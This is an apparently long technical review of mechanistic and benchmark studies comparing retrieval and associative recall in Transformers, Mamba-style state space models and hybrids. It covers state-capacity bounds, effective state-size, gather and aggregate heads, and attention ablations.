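Each architecture needs its own learning-rate search, and often each width does too. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), a hybrid of Mamba and Transformer blocks with width 256 had its lowest loss, 3.615, at a learning rate of 0.003. At width 1,024, the best rate was 0.001, with a loss of 3.186. Keeping the rate at 0.003 would have given a loss of 3.559 and made the extra width look almost useless. If the best rate is at the edge of the range tested, the search should cover a wider range, because a better rate may lie beyond that edge.

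The number of seeds determines how much a failure can show. If three runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). If ten runs all fail, it could still be as high as 26%. Ten runs are affordable for small models but not for large ones. Allen-Zhu's largest runs cost about $100,000 each, so he trained each model at two or three learning rates instead of repeating seeds. That tests whether a result holds up in a second run, but it can't measure how often training succeeds.

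Models being compared should have equal memory as well as equal numbers of parameters. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) matches both across its recurrent models, each with a state of 262,144 numbers per layer, but reports a single peak learning rate for all models unless otherwise stated. A performance gap between two of them could therefore still arise because that learning rate suits one better than the other.

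A comparison between architectures can be unfair even when the models have equal parameters and ample memory, if a model's depth and width are poorly chosen. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained two Mamba models with 150 million parameters to copy strings. The model with 24 layers of width 1,024 reached 16% accuracy, while the one with 12 layers of width 1,408 reached 100%. The deeper model had about 45% more state in total but less in each layer, so researchers should report the state per layer as well as the total.

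A comparison should also give the score for guessing in each version of the task. Returning a random value from the string scores 0.068 with 32 pairs but 0.16 with eight. A model may have found a better way to guess than the researchers thought of, so the comparison should include a test such as the rebinding control. That control needs no further training, only a second copy of the test strings with the values reassigned.

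## Testing what the mechanism predicts

The interventions show that on AR, two-layer Attention uses one layer to link the key to the value and another to fetch the answer, while Mamba does both in one layer. With only one layer, Attention should therefore fail and Mamba should not. The accuracies of the two-layer models alone would give no reason to expect this difference.

### One layer or two

Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models to check this. Attention failed to learn AR, and so did Based, whose only remaining layer was a convolution. Mamba did not need a second layer, and at width 256 it scored five percentage points higher without one, a difference of 16 strings out of 320. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test strings, but it could come from a lucky training run. Hyena scored 31.56% with one layer and 29.69% with two, a difference of six strings, which is well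 within chance.

Earlier studies had found that one-layer Transformers perform poorly at induction, so the result for Attention was expected. The result for Mamba was a riskier test of the interventions, because a two-layer model could have relied on its second layer in a way the interventions did not detect.

A single attention layer fails because it has to weight the 3 in `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C` without using the C before it. To answer anyway, it would have to pass on all the values and their positions in one vector, and the model would then have to pick out the right value.

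Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this becomes expensive as strings grow. In their argument, Alice knows the k values in a string, each of them 0 or 1, and Bob knows which key matches the query. If a one-layer Transformer can solve the task, Alice can add up what her tokens contribute to each attention head and send Bob the totals. He adds the contributions of his own tokens and works out the answer. But Alice doesn't know which value Bob needs, so her message must contain at least k bits. For h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number, the message has Chmp bits, where C is a constant. A string has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

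hmp ≥ (n − 1)/(2C).

Two layers are enough, with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The bound doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at the size that Arora and colleagues tested, because the strings in AR are too short. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, 32 values take up at most 32 × 13 = 416 bits, while a single head of width 256 with 32-bit numbers gives hmp = 8,192 bits. The proof shows why a one-layer solution would scale badly, and the failed runs show that training did not find one. Both results concern attention without a short convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that adding one lets a single layer solve the task.

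On ATR, removing a layer separates the architectures less sharply. Attention, Based and BaseConv become the three worst, as expected from the interventions, but Attention falls only from 96.25% to 74.69% at width 256. Part of the remaining score probably comes from memorising pairs in the grammar. The vocabulary also has only 20 tokens, so a single vector can carry more of the string than on AR. Testing the one-layer model on withheld pairs would help distinguish these explanations, because it could not rely on memorised pairs.

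### How much a fixed state can hold

A recurrent model keeps everything it will use from earlier tokens in its state, so it can distinguish only as many strings as the state has possible values. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove a limit on copying, a task in which a model reads a random string and then repeats it.

With four letters and strings of length five, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible strings, and it takes 10 bits to identify one. A state of 8 bits has 256 settings. The model starts its copy from one of these settings, and each setting leads to one output, so it can reproduce at most 256 of the 1,024 strings. It must fail on at least 75% of them. For an alphabet of D letters, strings of length L and a state with S settings,

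error ≥ 1 − S/Dᴸ.

A state that can store over one bit less than the L log₂ D bits in the string therefore fails more than half the time. More parameters or a better update rule cannot help, because the argument depends only on the number of settings the state can take.

Jelassi and colleagues also describe a two-layer Transformer that can copy very long strings. The first layer collects the last n tokens at every position. The second finds the earlier place where the same n tokens occurred and returns the token that followed them. This works unless the string contains the same run of n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26 and runs of five, it is less than 0.8%.

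To copy a string, a Transformer needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its memory grows in proportion to the length because it keeps every token. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum memory any model needs to copy the string. Attention's advantage in copying therefore comes from having memory that grows with the string, rather than from storing the string more compactly.

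The limit matters only when the input is long compared with the state. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The 32 pairs in AR are 64 tokens of at most 13 bits each, so storing them takes at most 832 bits. A Mamba layer with 256 channels would have 8,192 bits even if it kept only one 32-bit number per channel. The limit therefore can't explain why the widest Mamba model answers nearly a tenth of its AR queries incorrectly.

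Arora and colleagues cite the copying result to show that direct retrieval in SSMs has less capacity than induction. Their claim goes further than the proof, which concerns the size of the state, not where the model links a key to its value. The Based architecture uses induction, but the linear attention that retrieves its answers has a fixed-size state, so the same limit applies to it.

Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples, even with a state large enough to hold the string. This difference is weak evidence for a memory limit, because Trockman and colleagues later made Mamba learn copying much faster by changing only its initial weights.

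If a Transformer copies by looking up the last few letters, it should make mistakes when those letters occur twice, followed by different letters each time. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by putting a repeated run of letters into every test string. Accuracy stayed about the same for runs of up to four letters and began to fall at five, so the model was probably matching about five letters at a time. Ordinary random strings rarely contain such repeats, so the model's accuracy on them did not reveal this weakness.

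They also varied how much a model has to store while keeping the content of the task the same. The model receives a string and a short run of letters from it, and has to return the letters that follow the run. If the run comes last, the model has to store the whole string before it reads the run, but if the run comes first, it needs to store only the run and can search the string as it reads. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, the recurrent models did poorly on longer strings when the run came last and perfectly when it came first. Since they could match and copy when the run came first, they most likely failed in the other order because they had to store more.

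### How much of the state a model uses

A state can be large enough for a task and still go mostly unused. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much of its state a layer uses. For a given input sequence, a layer's outputs can be written as weighted sums of its inputs. The weights form a matrix T, where Tᵢⱼ is the weight of token j in output i. At any point in the sequence, one block of T connects the inputs before that point to the outputs from that point on. The effective state-size (ESS) at that point is the rank of this block, or its number of linearly independent rows.

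Two simple layers show why the rank measures memory. Take a string of four numbers and cut it after the second. A layer that outputs the running total gives all the earlier inputs a weight of 1, so the block is

1 1
1 1

and its rank is 1. One number, the total so far, is all that the layer has to remember. A layer that repeats each input two steps later has the block

1 0
0 1

with rank 2, because it has to remember both numbers separately.

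In a trained layer, tiny weights can raise the rank without affecting the output much. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore use the block's singular values σ, which measure the strength of its independent components, and convert them to shares pₘ = σₘ/Σσ. Then

ESS = exp(−Σ pₘ ln pₘ).

Two components of equal strength give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. If a layer's weights depend on the input, as in attention and Mamba, the rank is only a lower bound on the state size the layer needs.

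Parnichkun and colleagues trained two-layer models on multi-query associative recall, using softmax attention and three forms of linear attention. They varied the number of key–value pairs, the string length and the state size. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state size (ESS) per pair than with state size per pair.

The measure also separates two causes of low accuracy. Models with a state size of 8 used nearly all of it and got worse as the number of pairs grew. Parnichkun and colleagues call this state saturation, and only a larger state can fix it. With 128 pairs, some models had plenty of unused state, but their ESS did not rise during training, which they call state collapse. Collapse affected the two forms of linear attention whose old state can decay, but not the one without decay. Better initialization or training might help, but a larger state would probably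 just add unused memory.

They also used ESS to predict the effect of shrinking a layer. If a layer uses little of its state, a smaller layer should be able to replace it. They trained smaller layers to imitate layers with a state size of 256. At every smaller size they tried, the imitation was worse when the original had a higher ESS. To an engineer compressing a model, ESS is therefore more useful than state size, because all the originals had the same state size.

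In language models, recall may depend on how the ESS changes during a text. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four models with a billion parameters each and measured the ESS at tokens that separate passages. It fell most sharply in softmax attention, less in linear attention with input-dependent decay, hardly at all in linear attention with fixed decay, and not at all in linear attention without decay. The first three models had similar perplexity on ordinary text, but on a perplexity measure that tests recall of word pairs from the context, all four ranked in roughly the same order as their drops in ESS. This is consistent with the idea that a model recalls better if it can clear its state, but the study compared only four models, and they differed in other ways too.

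ESS measures how much information a layer carries forward, but not which tokens that information comes from. In Boesch and Wee's distractor test, a recurrent layer could fail because it stored almost nothing or because it stored the distractors. ESS might distinguish these two cases, but telling whether a layer had stored the distractors or the right pairs would require an intervention.

### Query–answer pairs missing from training

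Arora and colleagues present the search for induction as a way to check that a model has learned a robust solution. If induction is more robust, models that use it should do better on ATR pairs withheld from training, but the experiment with such pairs does not support this prediction.

Attention and BaseConv both use induction, yet Attention scored 68.12% on unseen pairs at width 256, while BaseConv got hardly any right. H3 retrieves directly and generalised nearly as well as Attention, despite poor scores on seen pairs. Mamba, which also retrieves directly, reached 65.00% at width 128, the second-highest score overall. The paper labels this figure as accuracy on seen pairs, but the context suggests it means unseen pairs. If so, Mamba's best model got only ten fewer of the 320 queries right than Attention at width 256, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

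Arora and colleagues conclude that induction was not the more general mechanism. This counts against treating any one mechanism as the robust one, and against rating an architecture lower because it retrieves directly. In their discussion section, they still call induction highly general, partly because it appears in several architectures and on both tasks. Those appearances show that models often learn induction, but they don't show that it works better on new pairs.

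Copying a token's identity to another position should work for any token, but in ATR the model also has to work out which token is the parent, which could explain why induction fails on unseen pairs. If c and q never occurred as a query and its answer in training, the first layer might send the information about c to a more familiar parent. The second layer would then fetch the wrong token, even though both steps of induction worked as usual. Restoring the vector at the right value token shows that the model uses a link there when it has one, but it doesn't show what rule the model followed to choose that token. This rule may matter more for new pairs than the number of layers.

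### Reusing one solution at every length

Recurrent layers apply the same update at every token, so a model that has learned the right update from short strings should be able to reuse it on long ones. An attention layer has all the earlier tokens available at each step, so it could learn a different way to combine them for every length. Measuring accuracy at a single length would not reveal any such difference.

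Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this with state tracking. Their term refers to the step from n to n + 1 in a mathematical proof, not to the two-step retrieval in AR. In their main task, the model adds numbers modulo m. For 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, the running sums are 2 3 3 1 0, so the answer is 0. They used three forms of training:

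- With outcome supervision, the model gives only the final answer.
- With aligned chain-of-thought, it gives the running sum after each input.
- With ordinary chain-of-thought, it reads the whole string and then writes out all the running sums.

For each setting, the study looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. It took over 200,000 training runs in total. With m = 2, outcome supervision and strings of up to ten numbers, a six-layer Transformer needed 549 examples, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, needed 21. With strings of up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 64 examples, and the Transformer did not learn the task even with the largest training set.

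To measure reuse, they compared one model trained on all lengths from 2 to L with separate models for each length. If Nₙ is the number of examples needed for length n alone and N_joint the number needed for all lengths together, the sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L)/N_joint.

Suppose a model needs 100 examples for each of nine lengths when trained on them separately, but 300 in total when trained on them together. Then κ is 900/300, or 3, and examples of one length must have helped with others. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret a κ near 1 as a sign that the model learns a separate solution for each length, and a κ below 1 as a sign that those solutions interfere with each other.

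For addition modulo 5, the Transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format, and only 0.28 with ordinary chain-of-thought. The LSTM and a state space model with a dense update (Dense-SSM) had κ well above 1 in the other two formats. The results were similar for combining permutations, and for Transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia.

A low κ need not mean interference, because some lengths may be harder than others. With aligned chain-of-thought, the Transformer needed 528 examples for length five alone and about 3,900 for length ten. If the joint training set is split equally among the nine lengths, it needs about 35,000 examples to include 3,900 of length ten. Nine separate models would need fewer in total, so κ would be below 1 even if the solutions did not interfere, and it might be near 1 even if they shared something.

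This objection does not explain the value of 0.28. With ordinary chain-of-thought, the Transformer needed 33 examples to learn length five and 30 to learn length ten, but about 1,100 to learn all lengths up to ten together. Divided equally, that is about 120 examples per length, about four times what a separate model needs. Learning several lengths together was clearly harder for the Transformer than learning each alone.

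κ is still a behavioural metric, since Ebrahimi and colleagues inferred sharing from the amount of training data and did not examine activations. An interchange intervention could test for sharing more directly. In a model trained on all lengths, one could save the activation that represents a running sum of 3 in a short string and insert it at a step in a longer string. If the model uses the same representation and update at both lengths, it should continue the sum from 3.

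Recurrence alone was not enough for sharing. Mamba's κ was slightly above the Transformer's with outcome supervision and aligned chain-of-thought, but far below those of the LSTM and the Dense-SSM. Mamba scales each number in its state separately, while the Dense-SSM multiplies the whole state by a matrix that depends on the current token, so every number can affect every other. Mamba and Attention had opposite results in the one-layer test on AR but similar results in this one. A prediction based on how a model retrieves a value may not hold for a task that requires updating one.

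The format also mattered for the LSTM and the Dense-SSM. Their κ fell to about 1 with ordinary chain-of-thought, which requires them to recall the inputs after reading the whole string. Copying puts the same kind of demand on a fixed state.

A higher sharing factor also went with better performance on lengths outside the training range. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested models on strings twice as long as the longest in training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With aligned chain-of-thought and an even mix of training lengths, the LSTM and the Dense-SSM scored at least 0.98. The Transformers scored no higher than 0.04 in any format, even those in which they had learned the training lengths perfectly.

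## Repeating the comparison in pretrained language models

A model trained only on recall has nothing to learn except retrieval. A pretrained language model learns to retrieve together with grammar, facts and arithmetic, and it has dozens of layers in which to do so. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the retrieval mechanism in four pretrained models:

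- Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer
- Falcon-Mamba-7B, an SSM made of Mamba layers without MLPs
- Llamba-8B, an SSM made of Mamba-2 layers and distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, which means that its training taught it to imitate that model
- Zamba-2-7B, a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer

The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One question asks for the central node of a Wi-Fi network and offers WPA, Access Point, WAP and Access Port as options A to D. To output the correct letter, B, the model has to know that the answer is an access point and retrieve the letter that labels it in the prompt.

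For comparison, Bick and colleagues used six benchmarks of facts and common sense, including ARC and HellaSwag, and called them knowledge-focused tasks. The tasks are scored by the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer option, so the model has no label to retrieve.

### Removing layers until MMLU fails

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the network still runs if a researcher removes a layer. Bick and colleagues removed layers one after another, starting with the last. In Llama, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, scores on the knowledge tasks declined steadily, but MMLU accuracy stayed almost constant until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply.

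They put that layer back and called the result the minimal model. For Llama, it contains 18 of the original 32 layers. They then removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Removing either of the last two layers cut MMLU accuracy sharply but hardly affected the knowledge tasks.

Next, they set the output of individual heads in those two layers to zero. In Llama, one head in layer 16 and one in layer 17 stood out (counting from 0). With only these two heads left in the last two layers, the minimal model scored 66.3% on MMLU and 39.1% on the knowledge tasks. Without the head in layer 16, MMLU accuracy fell to 24.4%, about chance level, while the knowledge score barely changed, at 39.2%.

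The effect is this large partly because Bick and colleagues had already removed the other 62 heads in the two layers, which left nothing to compensate for the loss. In the complete Llama model, disabling the ten heads most important for retrieval lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.1% to 61.9%, while disabling 20 lowered it to 38.1%. A few heads out of about a thousand still account for most of the score, but the complete model does not depend on any single head.

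### Gather and aggregate heads

The two heads in Llama work in sequence. Each answer option ends with a line break token. At the line break after "B. Access Point", the head in layer 16 attends to that option's tokens and writes a summary of them into the line break's vector. It does the same for the other three options. Bick and colleagues call this head a gather head.

The head in layer 17, called the aggregate head, then works at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. It attends to the four line breaks, mostly to the one that ends the correct option, and brings the information stored there to the final position. Earlier researchers had found a similar pair of heads in Chinchilla, a Transformer with 70 billion parameters, but thought the second head was specific to multiple-choice questions.

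Although an SSM has no attention weights, a researcher can compute how much weight its output gives each earlier input, as for the effective state-size, and can change those weights. Bick and colleagues used this to test their description in all three models. They kept only the weights within each option in the gather heads and only those on the last token of each option in the aggregate heads, and set these heads' other weights to zero. MMLU accuracy did not change. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of the weights, because the heads could no longer read any other tokens.

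The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent for the minimal models, with the other heads in the last two layers removed. Falcon-Mamba has 8,192 channels per layer, each with its own small state, and Bick and colleagues treat each channel as a head.

| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds | Without gather | Without aggregate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
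| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Llama falls to near-random accuracy when it loses either kind of head. Bick and colleagues describe all three models as collapsing to that level, but the SSMs stay 11 to 17 points above chance. In the SSMs, part of the answer must therefore reach the end of the prompt another way.

The SSM heads also spread their weights over neighbouring tokens, whereas Llama's heads concentrate theirs on a few. As a result, an SSM needs more heads for the same job. Llama's minimal model needs one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, Llamba's needs two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba's needs four to reach 86%.

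The same heads matter outside multiple-choice questions. Bick and colleagues tested associative recall in ordinary text by giving the complete Llama model a list of words paired with numbers and asking for the number paired with one of the words. With 20 pairs, accuracy was 85.6%. It fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

### What an MMLU score measures

These results suggest that part of the MMLU gap between SSMs and Transformers comes from SSMs failing to return the right letter, rather than from lacking knowledge. For example, a model may have learned that the answer is "Access Point" and still fail to return "B". Llamba-8B and Llama score about the same on the knowledge tasks, at 69.1% and 68.5%. On MMLU, Llamba scores 60.7% and Llama 68.1%. On SWDE, which tests extracting facts from web pages, Llamba scores 20.0% and Llama 90.8%.

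A comparison of two versions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark supports this explanation. They contain the same questions, but one scores the text of each option and the other presents the question as a conversation in which the model writes its answer. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score from 54.9% to 47.3% in the first version and from 84.3% to 49.3% in the second. The questions demand the same knowledge, so the larger drop must come from the format. (The two versions use different scoring rules, which makes the sizes of the drops only roughly comparable.)

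Bick and colleagues go further and say MMLU is primarily a test of retrieval, because the minimal Llama model does well on it with little knowledge. The model does score poorly on the knowledge tasks, at 39%. Guessing would average about 33%, since two of the six benchmarks offer two options and the others mostly four.

But to score 66% on MMLU, the minimal model must still contain much of the knowledge that the questions require, because retrieving a letter does not determine which option is right. It may do badly on the knowledge tasks because it has lost the last 14 layers, which could be needed to turn that knowledge into probabilities for whole phrases, whereas an MMLU answer requires only one letter. Giving the minimal model the ARC questions with lettered options would test this. A good score would show that it had kept the knowledge but lost the ability to express it as text.

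There is therefore strong evidence that MMLU requires retrieval, but only weak evidence that it requires little knowledge. Either way, a comparison of a Transformer with an SSM should include a version of each knowledge test that scores the full text of the answers.

Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 27.3% to 9.4%, while the knowledge score fell from 68.5% to 64.8%. Bick and colleagues did not compare this with disabling 20 random heads. Long calculations may be sensitive to any damage, so part of the fall on GSM8K may have little to do with retrieval.

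### Benchmark Profiling

The MMLU experiment tests one suspected requirement of one benchmark. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) extends the idea to ten abilities and ten benchmarks. The abilities include deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, long-term knowledge and contextual recall (finding details in a passage).

For each ability, they generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions with another language model. They then estimated how much each weight w of the tested model matters for those questions. The estimate is |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss, and it approximates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They set the 1.024% of MLP weights with the highest values to zero and ran the damaged model on every benchmark. With P for the original accuracy, Pₐ for the accuracy without ability a, and P₀ for chance, the ability impact score is

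AIS = (P − Pₐ)/(P − P₀).

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 85% to 79%, the score is 6/60, or 0.1.

Kim and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all of them Transformers. They report four findings:

- Most benchmarks depend on several abilities. On GSM8K, removing long-term knowledge had a larger effect (0.091) than removing quantitative reasoning (0.060).
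- Benchmarks with similar labels depend on different abilities. CommonsenseQA depends most on inductive reasoning, while Natural Questions, another test of knowledge, depends more on spatial and temporal reasoning.
- Programming benchmarks depend on the widest range of abilities. The highest score of all, 0.33, is for semantic relationships on HumanEval.
- Removing an ability sometimes helps, as on the logic benchmark LogiQA.

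The first three findings are plausible, but the numbers behind them are questionable. Kim and colleagues list some of the accuracies from which their impact scores should follow, and at least two of the scores don't match. Removing contextual recall lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 0.1789 to 0.1202, which gives an impact score of 0.33 by their formula, but their table has 0.088. On GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049, but the table has 0.072. Small differences in the ranking of abilities are hard to trust until someone explains these discrepancies.

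The fourth finding has little support. Kim and colleagues put the gain on LogiQA at one to two percentage points, but the lowest LogiQA score in their table is −0.0098. On a four-option test, where accuracy can be at most 75 points above chance, that score corresponds to a gain of at most 0.7 points. The gain on WinoGrande, the other benchmark with negative scores, is below 0.1 points. Random variation could easily produce either gain.

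Kim and colleagues also argue that the profiles of the three models agree, because all their similarity scores are above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is too low. Two models that depend on two abilities in opposite proportions, 75 to 25 and 25 to 75, would have a similarity score of 0.81, which is higher than the average of 0.64 that Kim and colleagues found.

Kim and colleagues checked the method in two ways. First, ten volunteers sorted a sample of the questions by ability and chose the intended label 92% of the time. Second, a model with damaged MLP weights still wrote fluently, whereas damaging the same share of all weights, including attention, cut GSM8K accuracy from 77% to about 10%. Neither check compared damaging the chosen MLP weights with damaging an equal number of random ones, which would show how specific the damage is.

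The method in its present form is unsuitable for comparing sequence architectures because it does not remove attention weights. It therefore leaves gather and aggregate heads intact, and it would have no weights to remove in Falcon-Mamba, which has no MLPs.

### Why two studies disagree about SSMs

Bick and colleagues conclude that Transformers and SSMs use the same mechanism for retrieval. But Arora and colleagues found that the mechanisms differ, at least between layers. Attention layers use induction, while Mamba layers in most cases use direct retrieval.

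Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of models, arguing that shallow models trained on synthetic tasks may develop mechanisms that do not carry over to full language models.

Later experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that the task and the available components also matter. Mamba without convolutions used two-layer induction on ATR, even though the model was just as small and the task just as artificial. Distance may be one reason. Mamba's four-token convolution can link key and value in AR, but the letter and the line break in "B. Access Point" are about four tokens apart, just beyond its reach, and most MMLU options are longer. A pretrained Mamba model cannot summarise these options with one convolution, so it may need a whole layer for the first step.

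This explanation is incomplete, because Mamba with its normal convolutions still retrieved directly on ATR, where many pairs are also too far apart for the filter to span.

Part of the disagreement also comes from the level of description. "Gather" and "aggregate" describe what happens to the information without specifying which component does it. In that sense, Mamba's convolution and state update also gather and aggregate on AR, but within a single layer.

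The methods also differ in what they can detect. Removing a whole Mamba layer removes both its convolution and its state update, so it cannot reveal two separate steps within the layer. The first tests by Arora and colleagues had the same limitation.

The evidence from pretrained SSMs is weaker than one would expect from the number of models. Llamba learned to imitate Llama layer by layer, and its retrieval heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17, so training may simply have copied the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba is the only pure SSM in the study that did not learn from a Transformer, so the claim that SSMs develop this mechanism on their own rests mostly on it. Its retrieval heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64. Bick and colleagues tested them on MMLU, but report word–number list results only for the Llama, Llamba and Zamba-2 families.

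To separate these explanations, a researcher could give Falcon-Mamba the word–number list twice, once with each number directly after its word and once with ten filler tokens in between. Each time, the researcher would replace the queried word in the list, then restore the original activations between layers and inside them, at the outputs of the convolution and the state update. If distance explains the disagreement, one layer should do both steps when the word and number are adjacent, and the steps should be split across two layers when the word and number are far apart. If size and pretraining explain it, the steps should be split across two layers in both cases. Training a small Mamba on AR with the same number of filler tokens would test the effect of distance without pretraining.

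### Recall of random sequences in seven models

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from more models, though its test is less specific. It covers four Transformers (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), two Mamba models (130 million and 7 billion parameters) and RecurrentGemma-9B. RecurrentGemma is a hybrid in which every third layer is attention, although Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues count it as a state space model.

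Each prompt contains one token A many times, with random tokens in between, and ends with A. A model that retrieves should give extra probability to the tokens that followed A earlier. Averaging over 5,000 random prompts cancels any preference for particular tokens. All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed A. How strongly they favoured each one depended on whether it appeared early or late in the prompt, but this effect did not separate Transformers from SSMs.

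In a second test, the prompt contained five triples, such as B A H and C A F, spaced far apart among random tokens, and ended with the first two tokens of one triple. If it ended with B A, the model should predict H. The Transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the right token the highest probability. The two Mamba models were less reliable, especially when the triple was near the end of the prompt. If their memory simply faded over time, they would have had more trouble with the early triples.

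To find the components responsible, Bajaj and colleagues first disabled attention heads in the Transformers. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and disabled the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the probability of the tokens after A more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did. However, the probabilities are small, and even in Llama, where the effect was largest, disabling 100 heads lowered the average probability by only 0.0002.

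In the other three models, they ranked the channels of the recurrent blocks by the absolute value of each channel's output multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of the correct token. They then set the top-ranked channels to zero. The table shows the percentage by which the recall signal in the first test fell. A negative number means that it rose.

| Model | Top 1% | Random 1% | Top 5% | Random 5% | Top 10% | Random 10% |
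|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 67.8 | −91.7 | 98.4 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 11.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | −17.2 | 9.6 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 96.9 | 58.9 |

At 5% and 10%, removing the chosen channels did more damage than removing random ones in every model. At 1%, the results were erratic. Removing random channels did more damage in two models, and in Mamba-130M it almost doubled the signal.

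The result at 5% shows that a small share of channels accounts for most of the recall in both Mamba models. This fits the concentration that Bick and colleagues found, but it does not show that the channels perform induction or any other specific procedure. The ranking is based on an estimate of how much removing each channel would change the log-probability, so a large effect was likely whatever the mechanism. Bajaj and colleagues do not claim a one-to-one equivalence between the channels and induction heads.

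### How hybrids divide the work

In a hybrid, a researcher can disable the attention and leave the recurrent layers of the same trained network intact. Bick and colleagues did this selectively in Zamba-2-7B. In nine attention heads, they zeroed only the attention weights from the last token to the rest of the prompt, so the heads could still gather information at earlier tokens. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on the knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. The unchanged Mamba-2 layers could not aggregate the prompt's information at the last token in place of those heads.

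Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, a workshop paper based on a bachelor's thesis, went further and removed all the attention. They tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid with 51 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. One in eight of Jamba's layers is an attention layer.

Michalak and Abreu tested whether the models could find one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. Without attention, all three models scored 0%. Michalak and Abreu then repeated the text and the question in the prompt. This can help a recurrent model, because it has already processed the question when it reads the text again and can store the relevant part, but the scores did not recover.

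They also removed attention gradually, keeping the heads with the lowest entropy in each layer, which concentrate their weight on the fewest tokens. They report that about 15% of heads, or five of 32 per layer in Jamba, were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The threshold is approximate, since they place Jamba's collapse at six heads per layer in one passage and at four in another.

Without attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks. The large drop on MMLU fits the finding that the benchmark requires retrieval. With five heads per layer, Jamba lost six points on MMLU and 9.1 on GLUE. Michalak and Abreu did not run these benchmarks on RecurrentGemma, so its failure to find the sentence could reflect damage to more than retrieval.

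They conclude from these results that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. The results support the first claim well for these models, if it means that the models cannot retrieve without attention. The second claim does not follow, because removing attention only tests whether the recurrent layers can retrieve alone. Those layers might still be necessary for retrieval, for example by preparing the information that attention later reads.

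One of Michalak and Abreu's own experiments suggests that they do. They switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while the model read the prompt, then switched it back on while it wrote its answer. The model scored 68.8%, compared with 50.3% when unmodified. Only the recurrent layers could move information between tokens during the reading, so any linking the answer required at that stage must have happened in those layers. When the model could not attend to the sentence it needed to find while writing, it scored 3.7%.

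Bajaj and colleagues' results for RecurrentGemma-9B support the same conclusion. Zeroing a selected tenth of the channels in its recurrent blocks removed nearly all of the recall signal. Zeroing random channels removed more than half, so some of the loss is general damage, but the selected channels clearly did something that recall required. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reached a similar conclusion about other hybrids.

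The best-supported account is therefore that attention does the final fetching in these hybrids and the recurrent layers help prepare it. Because the hybrids were trained with attention available, this is little evidence about what the same recurrent layers would learn without it.

### Replacing one head in an SSM

If the gap between the architectures comes from a few heads, putting those heads into an SSM should close much of it. Bick and colleagues tested this on a version of Llamba-8B. They trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

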